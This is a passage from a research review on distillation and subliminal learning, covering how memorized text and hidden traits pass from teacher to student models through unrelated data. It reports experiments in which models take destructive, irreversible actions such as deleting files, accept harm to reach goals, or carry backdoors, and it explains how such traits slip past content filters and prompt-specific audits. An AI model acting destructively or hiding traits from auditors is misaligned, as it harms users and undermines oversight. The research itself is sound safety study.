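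Both percentages are relative increases. For English to German, exact matches rose from 10.65% to 11.12% of the corpus. Extractive memorization rose from about 12,000 cases to 22,000, out of 48 million sentence pairs. The increase in extractive memorization disappeared in one of the two language pairs tested when the teacher compared several candidate translations instead of always taking the most probable next word.

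In 59% of the students' cases of extractive memorization, the teacher had generated the memorized text, which was not in the original translations. So when a descendant recites a text, its ancestor may never have trained on it.

### Facts missing from the student's data

In both experiments the students saw at least some of the original material. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether soft labels can carry facts missing from the student's data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify 6,000 sequences of random numbers into 1,000 randomly assigned categories, which it could learn only by memorizing them. A student with the same architecture then trained on the teacher's soft labels for some of the sequences and had to classify the rest.

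Students trained on 20%, 50% or 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest, respectively, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

A simpler model shows how this is possible. Suppose the teacher computes a score for each input as a weighted sum of 1,000 numbers, and the sign of the score determines which of two categories it picks. A model like this can memorize random categories for nearly 2,000 inputs, so suppose it has memorized 1,500. Each exact score gives the student one equation in which the teacher's 1,000 weights are the unknowns. With the scores for 1,000 of the inputs, the student can solve for the weights and recover the categories of the other 500. The category labels alone would not be enough, because each one gives only the sign of a score.

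Language models are harder to solve than this, and the GPT-2 students never recovered all the missing facts. The teacher had also memorized all the examples thoroughly in a short fine-tuning run. Still, the experiments show that a student can learn a fact that was removed from its data. Much of the information was in the teacher's small probabilities. In a related test with simpler networks, setting the smallest values in each soft label to zero made students worse at recovering the missing facts.

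Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, looked for the same effect with real text. They fine-tuned teachers on 5,500 instructions with answers, then distilled them on a separate 5,500. Attacks on GPT-2 students with 774 million weights identified which examples the teacher had trained on with an average AUC of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.58 for students with 124 million weights.

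The evidence of recall is weaker. For 11.35% of the samples, the student reproduced as many tokens as the teacher. The rates were highest for classification and for questions about a supplied passage, where a model can often work out the answer from the prompt. The study did not test a student whose teacher was trained without those samples, so it is unclear how often the student answered from the prompt alone.

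Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) did use such controls in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, training many small teachers with and without particular examples and distilling each one. On average, distillation made it harder to tell which examples the teacher had seen, but for some examples it gave almost no protection. In one case, predictions on ten other images, only two of which showed birds, could be used to tell with 73% accuracy whether the teacher had trained on a certain picture of a parrot.

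### Why the results differ

| | Borkar and colleagues | Dankers and Raunak | Behrens and Zdeborová |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Continue web text | Translate sentences | Classify random sequences |
| Labels | Soft and hard | Hard | Soft |
| Student's size | About a ninth of the teacher's | Smaller than the teacher | Same as the teacher |
| Original data the student saw | All passages (soft labels) or their openings (hard labels) | All source sentences, 18.4% of translations | 20% to 80% of sequences |
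| Comparison | Same-size model trained on the original text | Same-size model trained on the original translations | Random guessing |

Label type does not explain why the first two studies disagree, because the hard-label student in Borkar and colleagues' study also memorized less than its baseline. The task may matter more. A translation model has the source sentence to work from, and the teacher's translations were less varied than the originals, which may have left the student more capacity for memorization. The translation students were also trained from scratch, while the Pythia students were already pretrained. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

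Unlike the third study, the first two compare a student with a model trained directly on the original data. That comparison shows whether distillation is safer than ordinary training, but measuring persistence requires a comparison with the student of a teacher that never saw the text. A student could memorize less than the directly trained model and still have inherited some memorization from its teacher, if it memorized more than the student whose teacher never saw the text.

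This difference also helps explain why the studies disagree about temperature. At higher temperatures, Borkar and colleagues found less recitation, but Behrens and Zdeborová found that more information about missing facts reached the student, and Jagielski and colleagues found that their attacks worked slightly better. A higher temperature flattens the target, which trains the student less strongly to reproduce one exact token but reveals more about how the teacher ranks the others. Raising the temperature could therefore make a student less likely to recite a text while making the teacher's training data easier to detect.

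### A rare document that the teacher barely remembers

The teachers in these studies had mostly memorized the text well and trained on it recently. A document that appeared once, early in pretraining, would be much harder to pass on. A student that learns about the document only through the teacher can contain no more information about it than the teacher does. In the OLMo 2 experiment described earlier, one copy of a document seen early in mid-training had an average effect of only about 0.018 nats per token by the end of that stage.

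If the teacher would otherwise have given a token a probability of 10%, that effect raises it to about 10.18%. A soft label records the difference exactly, although nobody could recognize it without a twin of the teacher. With hard labels, the teacher would choose the token about two more times in every thousand. To detect this with the same error rates as in the earlier calculation, one would need

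n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.0018² ≈ 170,000

samples of the next token after exactly the same words. Combining the evidence from all the document's tokens would lower the number, but the teacher would still have to write repeatedly from the document's own wording. Distillation prompts about other subjects would rarely lead it there.

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, measured how much of a planted text survives in what a model writes. They fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on movie reviews or news articles with artificial texts planted among them, then had it write a new dataset of the same size. A planted text had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable in the new dataset as in the model itself. The most unusual texts were the easiest to detect in the model but almost impossible to detect in its writing, because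 they had little to do with what the model was asked to write. Even planted texts that began like ordinary reviews left mainly slight changes in which words appeared together.

The translation experiments gave similar results. Students rarely reproduced translations in which the teacher had low confidence. Teachers were also less likely to pass on text that a model could predict well only if it had been trained on that text.

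So distillation on text the teacher wrote will probably pass on nothing detectable about a rare early document by itself. Soft labels could pass on a little more, particularly if the student has similar capacity to the teacher and trains on closely related text. The risk is more serious for a passage the teacher can reproduce word for word, usually because its training data contained many copies.

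A recall test, however, can miss traces of the teacher's data in a student. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) distilled teachers that could see a reference answer in their prompt into students that could not. The student's loss on that answer was almost useless for detecting whether the teacher had used it, with an AUC of 0.516 for one mathematics model. But when the researchers had the students write new answers and compared their token probabilities with those of models trained without the records, the average AUC over 15 students was 0.875. Because those teachers had the answer in their prompt during distillation, the trace was far stronger than any that a partly memorized document would leave.

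## Can a student acquire a teacher's trait from data that never mention it?

A teacher passes on little of a rare document because it seldom writes about the document's subject. A trait, such as a favourite animal or a readiness to take risks, can spread more widely because it may slightly alter everything the teacher writes. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues released a preprint showing that a student can acquire such a trait from text with no apparent connection to it. They called the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

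### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

The procedure is simple enough for others to repeat, as van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) did in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Researchers use a system prompt (a standing instruction) to tell a chat model that it loves owls, or they instil the trait by fine-tuning. They ask this teacher to continue thousands of short sequences of three-digit numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt, and ask this student to name its favourite animal.

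The main control is a second student trained the same way on numbers from the original model without the owl prompt. It shows how much training on numbers alone changes the answers. Cloud and colleagues also trained students on numbers from teachers that favored other animals, and these students almost never named the target animal.

The effect can be very large. In an experiment by van der Weijden and colleagues, a student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump mentioned Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. Both students were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained on 10,000 number sequences. A simple classifier trained to distinguish the numbers of a teacher that favoured pandas from the control numbers reached an AUC of only 0.53, barely better than guessing.

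The effect was also uneven. Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named that animal less often than the control did. Chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers did. Gemma 3 4B showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none. After the animal training, the share of Qwen's answers that named a single animal as requested also fell from about 99% to about 50%.

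Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the data were computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misaligned behaviour instead of a favourite animal. But it generally failed when the teacher and student had different base models. Shuffling the numbers also removed most of the effect, which suggested that it depended on their order.

### Why shared starting weights help

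Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a common starting point might matter. The argument takes a few lines for one small step and a squared-error loss.

Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs on that input have then moved by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step at learning rate η to reduce the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's, it moves by

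student's step = η × Jᵀ(JΔ)

(leaving out a constant factor). The dot product of this step with the teacher's is

Δ · (student's step) = η × ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η × |JΔ|²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's, whatever the input. The product is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect its output for that input. If Δ came from a gradient step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, training the student to imitate the teacher on numbers cannot, to a first approximation, reduce the student's preference for owls.

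A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Its score for owls is a + b, and its score for a particular number is a − 2b. Both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. Training the teacher raises each weight by 0.1, so its owl score rises to 0.2 and its number score falls to −0.1. The student trains only to match the teacher's number score. Gradient descent reaches −0.1 by moving a to −0.02 and b to 0.04, which also raises the student's owl score to 0.02.

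A student with different starting weights has no such guarantee. If its number score started at −0.3, it would have to raise that score to reach −0.1. It would do so by increasing a by 0.04 and reducing b by 0.08, which would lower its owl score by 0.04.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem holds near the shared starting point and does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tracked the alignment in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student imitated only extra teacher outputs that did not represent any digit. The alignment stayed weakly positive throughout training and helped the student learn to recognize digits.

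The theorem also does not directly cover the usual owl experiment, in which the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt. That teacher has the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero. Something else must explain how the prompt's effect ends up in the student's weights.

### What the student learns from the numbers

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced the transfer of traits to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. When they left these positions out of the student's training loss, the transfer disappeared, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. An early proposal was that raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of certain numbers, which then appear more often in the teacher's text, but Schrodi and colleagues showed that transfer continues without those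 numbers.

That result locates the signal in the text but does not explain how it becomes a preference. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activations and thereby its behaviour. They measured two such shifts:

- teacher's vector = average of (activations with the trait prompt − activations with a neutral prompt)
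- student's vector = average of (activations after fine-tuning − activations before it)

The student's vector became closely aligned with the teacher's as the student trained. Adding the student's vector to the original model gave it the trait without any fine-tuning, and undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the trait. The researchers also removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its numbers, leaving the trait prompt in place. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the trait.

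This account predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the teacher's vector never made the original model name the animal, and none of the four transferred through numbers. The account also explains why transfer can fail between different models, because a vector's side effects on numbers differ from model to model. Steering OLMo 3 towards a trait made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the same trait.

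Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general explanation, which they call log-linearity. They start from the observation that a model's log-probabilities have a fairly simple structure. If s is a system prompt, p a question and r a response, then

log Pr(r | s, p) − log Pr(r | p) ≈ ⟨φ(s) − φ(∅), ψ(p, r)⟩

The left side measures how much the system prompt raises the response's log-probability. The right side is the dot product of two vectors, one for the behaviour requested in the system prompt and one for the question and response together. Vectors with about 10,000 dimensions are enough for a good approximation.

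A single number sequence has almost no connection with owls, and its score can be positive or negative. But the average score of responses that a teacher writes under the owl prompt cannot be negative, because this average is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Suppose the average is 0.01 and individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 10,000 examples, the expected total is 100, twice its standard deviation of 50. In their lecture notes, Syla and Li (2026) describe fine-tuning as moving the model in the direction of this total, so that it behaves as if it had been given the owl prompt.

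Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this using an existing collection of preferred and rejected answers instead of data written by a teacher. They scored each pair by how much a chosen system prompt favoured the preferred answer, then trained students on the highest-scoring pairs. When the prompt asked for Spanish, students began to answer in Spanish even though the selected pairs contained none. The selections also worked on students from other model families, which a purely model-specific signal would not explain. However, the experimenters chose the pairs with a particular trait in mind, and answers in ordinary language can hint at a trait in more ways than numbers can.

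These explanations are largely compatible. Divergence tokens concern where the signal is, steering vectors concern what changes in the student, and log-linearity concerns the way many faint signals add up. The explanations differ most on whether the signal is specific to one model.

### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. They varied the rank, which sets the size of LoRA's addition to the frozen weights, and trained each student on 10,000 examples. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and absent when they trained all the weights.

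How often a student showed the trait also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student trained under Qwen's default prompt named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time under that prompt, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. An auditor who tested such a student under a different prompt could easily miss the trait.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that the pattern across ranks came from using one learning rate for all of them, although low ranks need a higher rate. With the rate tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

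More data removed most of this difference. With 500,000 sequences, students at every rank acquired a strong preference, as did the fully fine-tuned student. Feng and colleagues suggest that acquiring a favourite animal is a simple change to a model, and that both low rank and plentiful data favour simple changes over memorizing individual sequences. They chose the learning rate that gave each student the strongest trait, so their figures show how strong transfer can become, not its usual strength.

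Other experiments count against the claim that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that students of Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text, showed nearly the same gain in log-probability for the trait at LoRA rank 256 (3.42 nats) as at rank 8 (3.87). In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer in a 160-million-weight model when they trained all its weights with plain gradient descent. Their result also contradicts Blank and colleagues' conclusion that transfer needs an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. LoRA makes subliminal learning easier to produce from a small dataset, but it is not the cause.

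### What a shared early history contributes

In most of this research, "shared initialization" means the teacher and student start from the same finished model. Tang and colleagues asked whether it matters if two models began pretraining from the same random weights, or saw the same data in the same order.

The team used small models from the Pythia family, including versions that other researchers had pretrained with one thing changed each time. Some versions started from the same random weights but were trained on the data in a different order. Others were meant to differ only in their starting weights but turned out not to, so the team trained new ones. They also used OLMo models with 1 billion weights, which differed in their starting weights, pretraining corpus or both.

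The researchers fine-tuned each teacher to favour an animal, had it write number sequences, and trained students on those sequences under many settings. A control student trained on numbers from the same base model without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control did. The gains are the increases in that probability over the matched control, in percentage points, counting only the runs where the student's probability was higher than every control's.

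| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain | 95th percentile | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia** | | | | |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86.1 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 34.9 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 8.0 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 9.4 | 61.1 |
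| **OLMo** | | | | |
| Same model | 86% | 9.6 | 30.2 | 50.2 |
| Same starting weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| Different starting weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 8.1 | 14.1 |
| Different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 6.4 | 12.2 |
| **Across sizes and families** | | | | |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 | 12.2 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 7.6 | 18.9 |

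Transfer was strongest by far within a single model, but it occurred in every condition. Among Pythia pairs that shared neither starting weights nor data order, 5,010 runs beat every control. Chance alone would produce more than 586 such runs only 5% of the time. This result rules out the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that shared initialization is required. Transfer between different models was still uncommon, since more than 80% of runs with these pairs failed to beat every control.

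In Pythia, sharing the starting weights helped preferences transfer between models much more than sharing the data order did. Even after two models with the same starting weights had trained on 300 billion tokens in different orders, preferences transferred between them more readily than between unrelated models. The starting weights therefore still affected how the models responded to fine-tuning. The theorem does not explain this, because the two models no longer had the same weights when distillation began.

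The OLMo results were different. Models that shared only their starting weights did no better than models that shared neither weights nor corpus, while sharing the corpus helped slightly. Training on a different corpus may change a model more than training on the same text in a different order, and so remove the advantage of shared starting weights, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

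The Pythia figures may also overstate what ordinary distillation would do. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text, although shorter training also produced a detectable effect. The training did little damage of this kind in OLMo.

### Frequencies, checkpoints and soft labels

Part of the signal in Pythia was simpler than earlier work had suggested. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then built artificial sequences by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. Students trained on these sequences acquired the preference 40% to 92% as strongly as students trained on the teacher's own text. In OLMo, the range was 5% to 36%. Shuffling had removed most of the effect in larger chat models, so the frequencies of individual numbers probably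 matter more in some models than in others.

The researchers also tested checkpoints from Pythia's 143,000 steps of pretraining. When the teacher and student both came from an early checkpoint, transfer through numbers was weak, even though the teacher strongly favoured the animal. Transfer rose sharply later in pretraining, at a different point in each model. Pairing teachers and students from different checkpoints showed that passing on a preference and acquiring one are separate abilities. In one model, a teacher from step 85,000 strongly affected students from later checkpoints, but a student from step 85,000 acquired little from any teacher. If a teacher fails to pass a preference to a student from the same checkpoint, that is therefore weak evidence that the teacher's numbers would be harmless to another model.

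Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student trained on its own continuations of ordinary text, with the teacher supplying soft labels. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The pairs included Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and Qwen models.

Most of this may not be subliminal in the strict sense. The text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities covered the word "bear" at every position. When Tang and colleagues used only the teacher's most probable tokens and removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-weight Pythia to the 410-million-weight one. A smaller effect remained when teacher and student were the same model.

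### More data, and traits that resemble the teacher's

Most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as recovering a hidden vector from noisy samples, which takes many samples because each contains little information about the vector.

In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how the result changes with the amount of data. They gave each teacher a preference for one of 16 animals and checked whether the student's preference for that animal grew more than its preference for any other animal on a fixed list. This happened for 2 of the 16 animals with 1,000 examples and for 14 with 40,000. A student of a tiger-loving teacher might favour lions at first, and tigers only with more data.

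Dong and colleagues found that students acquired more of the trait as the number of distinct examples rose, even when training was held at 60,000 examples in total. They also gave a teacher an "evil" system prompt and trained students on data unrelated to the prompt. Automated judges rated 10.7% of the students' answers as unsafe after 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for the control. A developer who finds no problem with a small pilot dataset could therefore still have one with the full dataset. However, the main experiments trained LoRA students with a single recipe, and the growth was irregular for some traits and models.

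Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can also miss transfer. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's data changed the student's log-probability for 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of 900 evaluations, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait. For example, training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for emerald raised "green" more than "emerald". These are gains over the original model, so an answer can gain the most and still be unlikely. All the teacher-student pairs started from the same checkpoint, so the study does not show whether related traits pass between different models.

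Abilities can transfer as well as preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that was trained to count letters in lists of words and then answered unrelated instructions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. The student could already count letters to some extent, so the training strengthened an existing ability rather than creating a new one.

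### Attitudes to harm

In practice, distillation uses helpful answers rather than random numbers, and the teacher and student often come from different model families. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether an attitude to harm passes between models under those conditions. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people when that helps it reach a goal, and another copy to avoid the risk. Both copies then answered the same science and mathematics questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, and the resulting data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

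They trained three smaller models on these answers and tested them on management decisions in which the efficient choice could hurt someone. The Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 58.7% of cases after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the harm-accepting one. Ministral 8B, which had barely responded to numbers in the replication, also shifted in the expected direction.

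Tang and Yen then tested the divergence-token explanation by excluding some positions from the student's loss. They excluded every position where one teacher chose the observed token and the other would have chosen a different one, about 2% of the text. For comparison, they excluded an equal number of other positions at random.

| Student | Gap in harm avoidance, full text | Random tokens left out | Divergence tokens left out |
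|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 points | 27.1 points | 19.6 points |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 23.5 points | 26.1 points | 9.5 points |

These few tokens accounted for much of the effect, but not all of it. The effect also persisted when another model rewrote the answers. After distillation, the researchers trained the students to prefer safer choices. The students then avoided harm more often, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still did so less often than a student of the original Qwen3-32B given the same safety training.

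The effect was weaker and less consistent when the teachers were versions of Mistral Small 3.2. The teacher's attitude also made no consistent difference to whether students refused harmful requests. Written reasoning can contain many more faint clues about an attitude than numbers can, so the result doesn't show that the answers were free of meaning related to harm.

### Agents that delete files

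Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested models that act through software tools. They trained a teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. The teacher then wrote plans for safe tasks such as listing files or generating reports. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "purge", and trained another copy of Llama on the rest.

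On ambiguous tasks, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of the increase came from the format of the training data, which taught students to act at once instead of investigating. A control student whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions reached 6.9%. In a second test, where the models could investigate before acting and the software carried out their commands, 33.9% of the biased student's attempts destroyed something permanently, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the original model.

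The size of the effect is very uncertain. In three training runs that differed only in their random seed, the rates of destructive first choices were 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. A test on realistic command-line tasks found the unsafe habit in 2 of 26 cases, too few to rule out chance.

The filter may have helped transmit the trait. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so which tasks remained could reflect the teacher's bias even if every remaining plan was harmless. The trait still transferred in larger models, where the filter removed little, so filtering cannot be the whole explanation.

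A teacher trained to be destructive only when a trigger phrase appeared did not pass on that behaviour. This may be because the teacher had learned it less firmly. However, *Beyond Owls* reports that backdoors can transfer.

### Would a trait from early data take this route?

All of these teachers got their traits shortly before distillation, from a system prompt, fine-tuning or both. The experiments therefore show that a trait from early pretraining data could reach a student through unrelated text, but not that such traits usually do.

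Tang and colleagues came closest to testing a small body of text as the source. For their soft-label experiments, they fine-tuned teachers on synthetic documents describing an animal as the one people love most, and about 500 documents were enough for the preference to pass to a student. Moving the statements of preference from the end of each document to the start greatly reduced transfer, even though the teacher was about equally biased. A teacher's behaviour therefore doesn't fully predict what it will pass on. But these documents were a late source, since the teachers saw them only after pretraining.

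Subliminal learning is strongest when the teacher and student are copies of one base model. But if the trait came from that model's pretraining data, the student would already have it through the copied weights, a problem the owl experiments avoid. For text to be the only route, the student must come from a base model that never trained on the source. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that transfer through numbers is much weaker and less reliable in that case.

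The imprinting results are a reason not to dismiss the risk, because ordinary reasoning text carried a strong attitude from Qwen3-32B to students from other model families. A direct test would use two teachers that differ only in whether their pretraining included the early source. Both would answer the same unrelated questions, and students from a third base model would train on one set of answers or the other. Any consistent difference between the two groups of students would be an effect of the source.

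## How long does a trait last when each model trains the next?

The experiments in the previous section end with a single student. If that student teaches another, and so on, the trait could fade, settle at some level or grow. Xie and Hu listed this as a question for future research in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (August 2026). A month later, Vo and colleagues reported on chains of ten students.

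### Ten generations of number sequences

Vo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, using 90 short examples for each copy. The examples paired 15 questions, such as "What's on your mind?", with answers that all mentioned owls. Each of these teachers then continued 30,000 number sequences. As in the single-step experiments, the researchers trained each teacher's first student on the continuations that passed a numbers-only filter. That student wrote the numbers used to train the next one, and the process continued to generation ten.

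Because every student starts as a fresh copy of the original model, the preference can pass down only through the numbers. The source is very small, at most 138,240 tokens counting all six passes over the examples. But each teacher trained on it just before its chain began, so it is not early-training data.

The researchers asked each model 20 new questions about which animal it would choose, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. An answer can mention an owl without expressing a preference for it, so a human annotator checked 340 answers and agreed with the count every time. The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers, while the teachers always did. Across three lineages, the rate fell to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth.

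The rate fell the most at the first step, which is also the only step that changes the kind of training data, from text about owls to numbers. Over the next nine steps, it fell by an average of about 10% of its value each time.

Counting only owl answers may miss part of what the students learned. The model expressed a preference for another species in 12 of 360 answers from generations five and ten, while comparison models did so in none of 960. Zhao and Zhong's finding that students often acquire a trait related to the teacher's may apply here.

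### Measuring the preference inside the model

The second measure is how far a student's internal activations have shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. Vo and colleagues calculated it in two steps:

- direction = average of (teacher's activations − original model's activations), scaled to length 1
- score = direction · (student's activations − original model's activations)

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, the direction was (0.6, 0.8), and a student's activations differed from the original model's by (50, 100). The student's score would be 0.6 × 50 + 0.8 × 100 = 110. If its teacher scored 165, the student would have kept 67% of the shift.

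For each lineage, the researchers took the direction from the teachers of the other two lineages, so a student could not score well just by copying its own teacher's quirks. The table gives the scores at layer 24 of 28.

| Lineage | Answers mentioning owls, generation 1 | Generation 10 | Internal shift (share of teacher's), generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53.3% | 20.0% | 73% | 58% |
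| Second | 58.3% | 18.3% | 80% | 58% |
| Third | 55.0% | 25.0% | 71% | 56% |

After the first step, the internal shift fell much more slowly than the visible behaviour. It was about the same at layer 16 (58% on average) and somewhat lower at layer 8 (47%).

In a control run of two generations without any owl training, scores stayed close to zero. A second control shows that a positive score can appear without a shift that produces the behaviour. In that lineage, the filter rejected nearly all of the teacher's answers, and the preference hardly reached the first student. The students in that lineage still scored 15% to 18% of their teacher's shift. But when the researchers added the tenth student's shift to the original model's activations, the model did not mention owls at any of the three main strengths they tested.

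### A preference that disappears with the system prompt

All the students trained with Qwen's default system prompt, and the tests above used the same prompt. When Vo and colleagues tested with an empty system prompt instead, the tenth-generation students mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, while the teachers still mentioned them in 75% to 87% of theirs.

With the empty prompt, the first students already mentioned owls in only 2 of 180 answers, compared with 100 of 180 under the default prompt. The simplest explanation is that the students learned a preference tied to the prompt they trained with. The wolf preference that Nief and colleagues studied after a single step depended on the prompt in much the same way.

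The internal shift persisted. With the empty prompt, it was positive for every question in all three lineages, at 26% to 29% of the teachers' shift. To test whether what the students had learned could still produce the preference, the researchers measured how each tenth-generation student's activations differed from the original model's under the default prompt, then added that difference to the original model's activations as it wrote each token of its answers. At the highest strength in the main results, the original model mentioned owls in 21.1% of answers with the default prompt and 18.9% with the empty one. Adding the shifts from the two control lineages produced no owl mentions.

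This shows that the learned shift is enough to cause the behaviour even with an empty prompt, but not that the student has a full-strength preference that the empty prompt blocks. The added shift, scaled to the same layer, was about seven times as large as the student's own shift along the teachers' direction when the prompt was empty. The student's preference may be too weak with an empty prompt to affect its answers. In either case, a tester who used only the empty prompt would find nothing, a problem discussed in a later section on auditing.

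### Teachers that behave alike but pass on different amounts

Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their random seed. All eight mentioned owls in every test answer, but the share of their number answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, because some teachers added words to the numbers. The student of the teacher with the lowest share had only 444 examples to train on.

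To see how much quantity mattered, the researchers trained students on subsets of 444 examples from a teacher that had successfully passed on its preference. These students mentioned owls in 3.9% of answers, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on all of that teacher's roughly 19,700 examples. The original model's rate on this older set of questions was 2.5%. Training on so few examples therefore prevented the transfer almost completely.

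Making the teacher's LoRA adapter larger surprisingly weakened the transfer of the owl preference. Two teachers with four times as many trainable weights mentioned owls in 72% and 83% of their answers to the number task. The filter removed those answers, and the first students mentioned owls in at most 1.7% of theirs. The lost data does not fully explain the weaker transfer, because numbers from one of these teachers still transferred the preference much less well than the original teacher's when the researchers matched the amount of data and used the original LoRA settings for the students.

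The researchers chose two of the three lineages because their teachers had high filter retention, so the decay rates describe those chains rather than chains with typical teachers. They also tested only one strong, harmless preference in one model, always trained with LoRA, and restarted each generation from the same base model. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that transfer would be weaker if the base model changed between generations.

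### What might happen after generation ten

The decline in the internal score slowed down. From generation one to five, each student kept an average of 95.5% of its predecessor's score, and from five to ten it kept 98.5%. Vo and colleagues found that a power law fits this pattern well. With k as the generation number,

score(k) ∝ k^(−0.11)

Fitted to the first seven generations, this formula predicted the next three to within 0.002. Starting from the score of 0.575 at generation ten, it gives

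score(100) = 0.575 × (100/10)^(−0.11) ≈ 0.45

Suppose instead that each later step keeps a constant 98.5%. Then

score(100) = 0.575 × 0.985^90 ≈ 0.15

| Generation | Power law | Constant 98.5% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | practically 0 |

The two rules are hard to tell apart near generation ten, where the power law implies that the next step keeps 99.0% of the score, within half a percentage point of the other rule. Over a long chain, that gap greatly changes how much of the score remains.

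The outlook for visible behaviour is even less certain. The researchers fitted two curves to the rate of owl answers:

- without a floor: 0.57 × 0.91^k
- with a floor: 0.23 + 0.44 × 0.73^k

At generation 100, the curve without a floor predicts about one owl answer in 20,000, and the curve with a floor predicts 23%. The curve with a floor fits slightly better, but the rate observed at generation ten (21.1%) is already below that floor, so ten generations are too few to tell which curve is right.

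Research on how human languages evolve offers a reason to doubt a permanent floor. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) draws on a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish about a chain of idealized learners, each of which learns from data produced by the one before. The chain converges on the learners' prior, the assumptions they held before seeing any data, so the starting data eventually stop mattering. If fine-tuned language models behaved like those learners, the owl preference would fall back to the original model's rate, which is close to zero.

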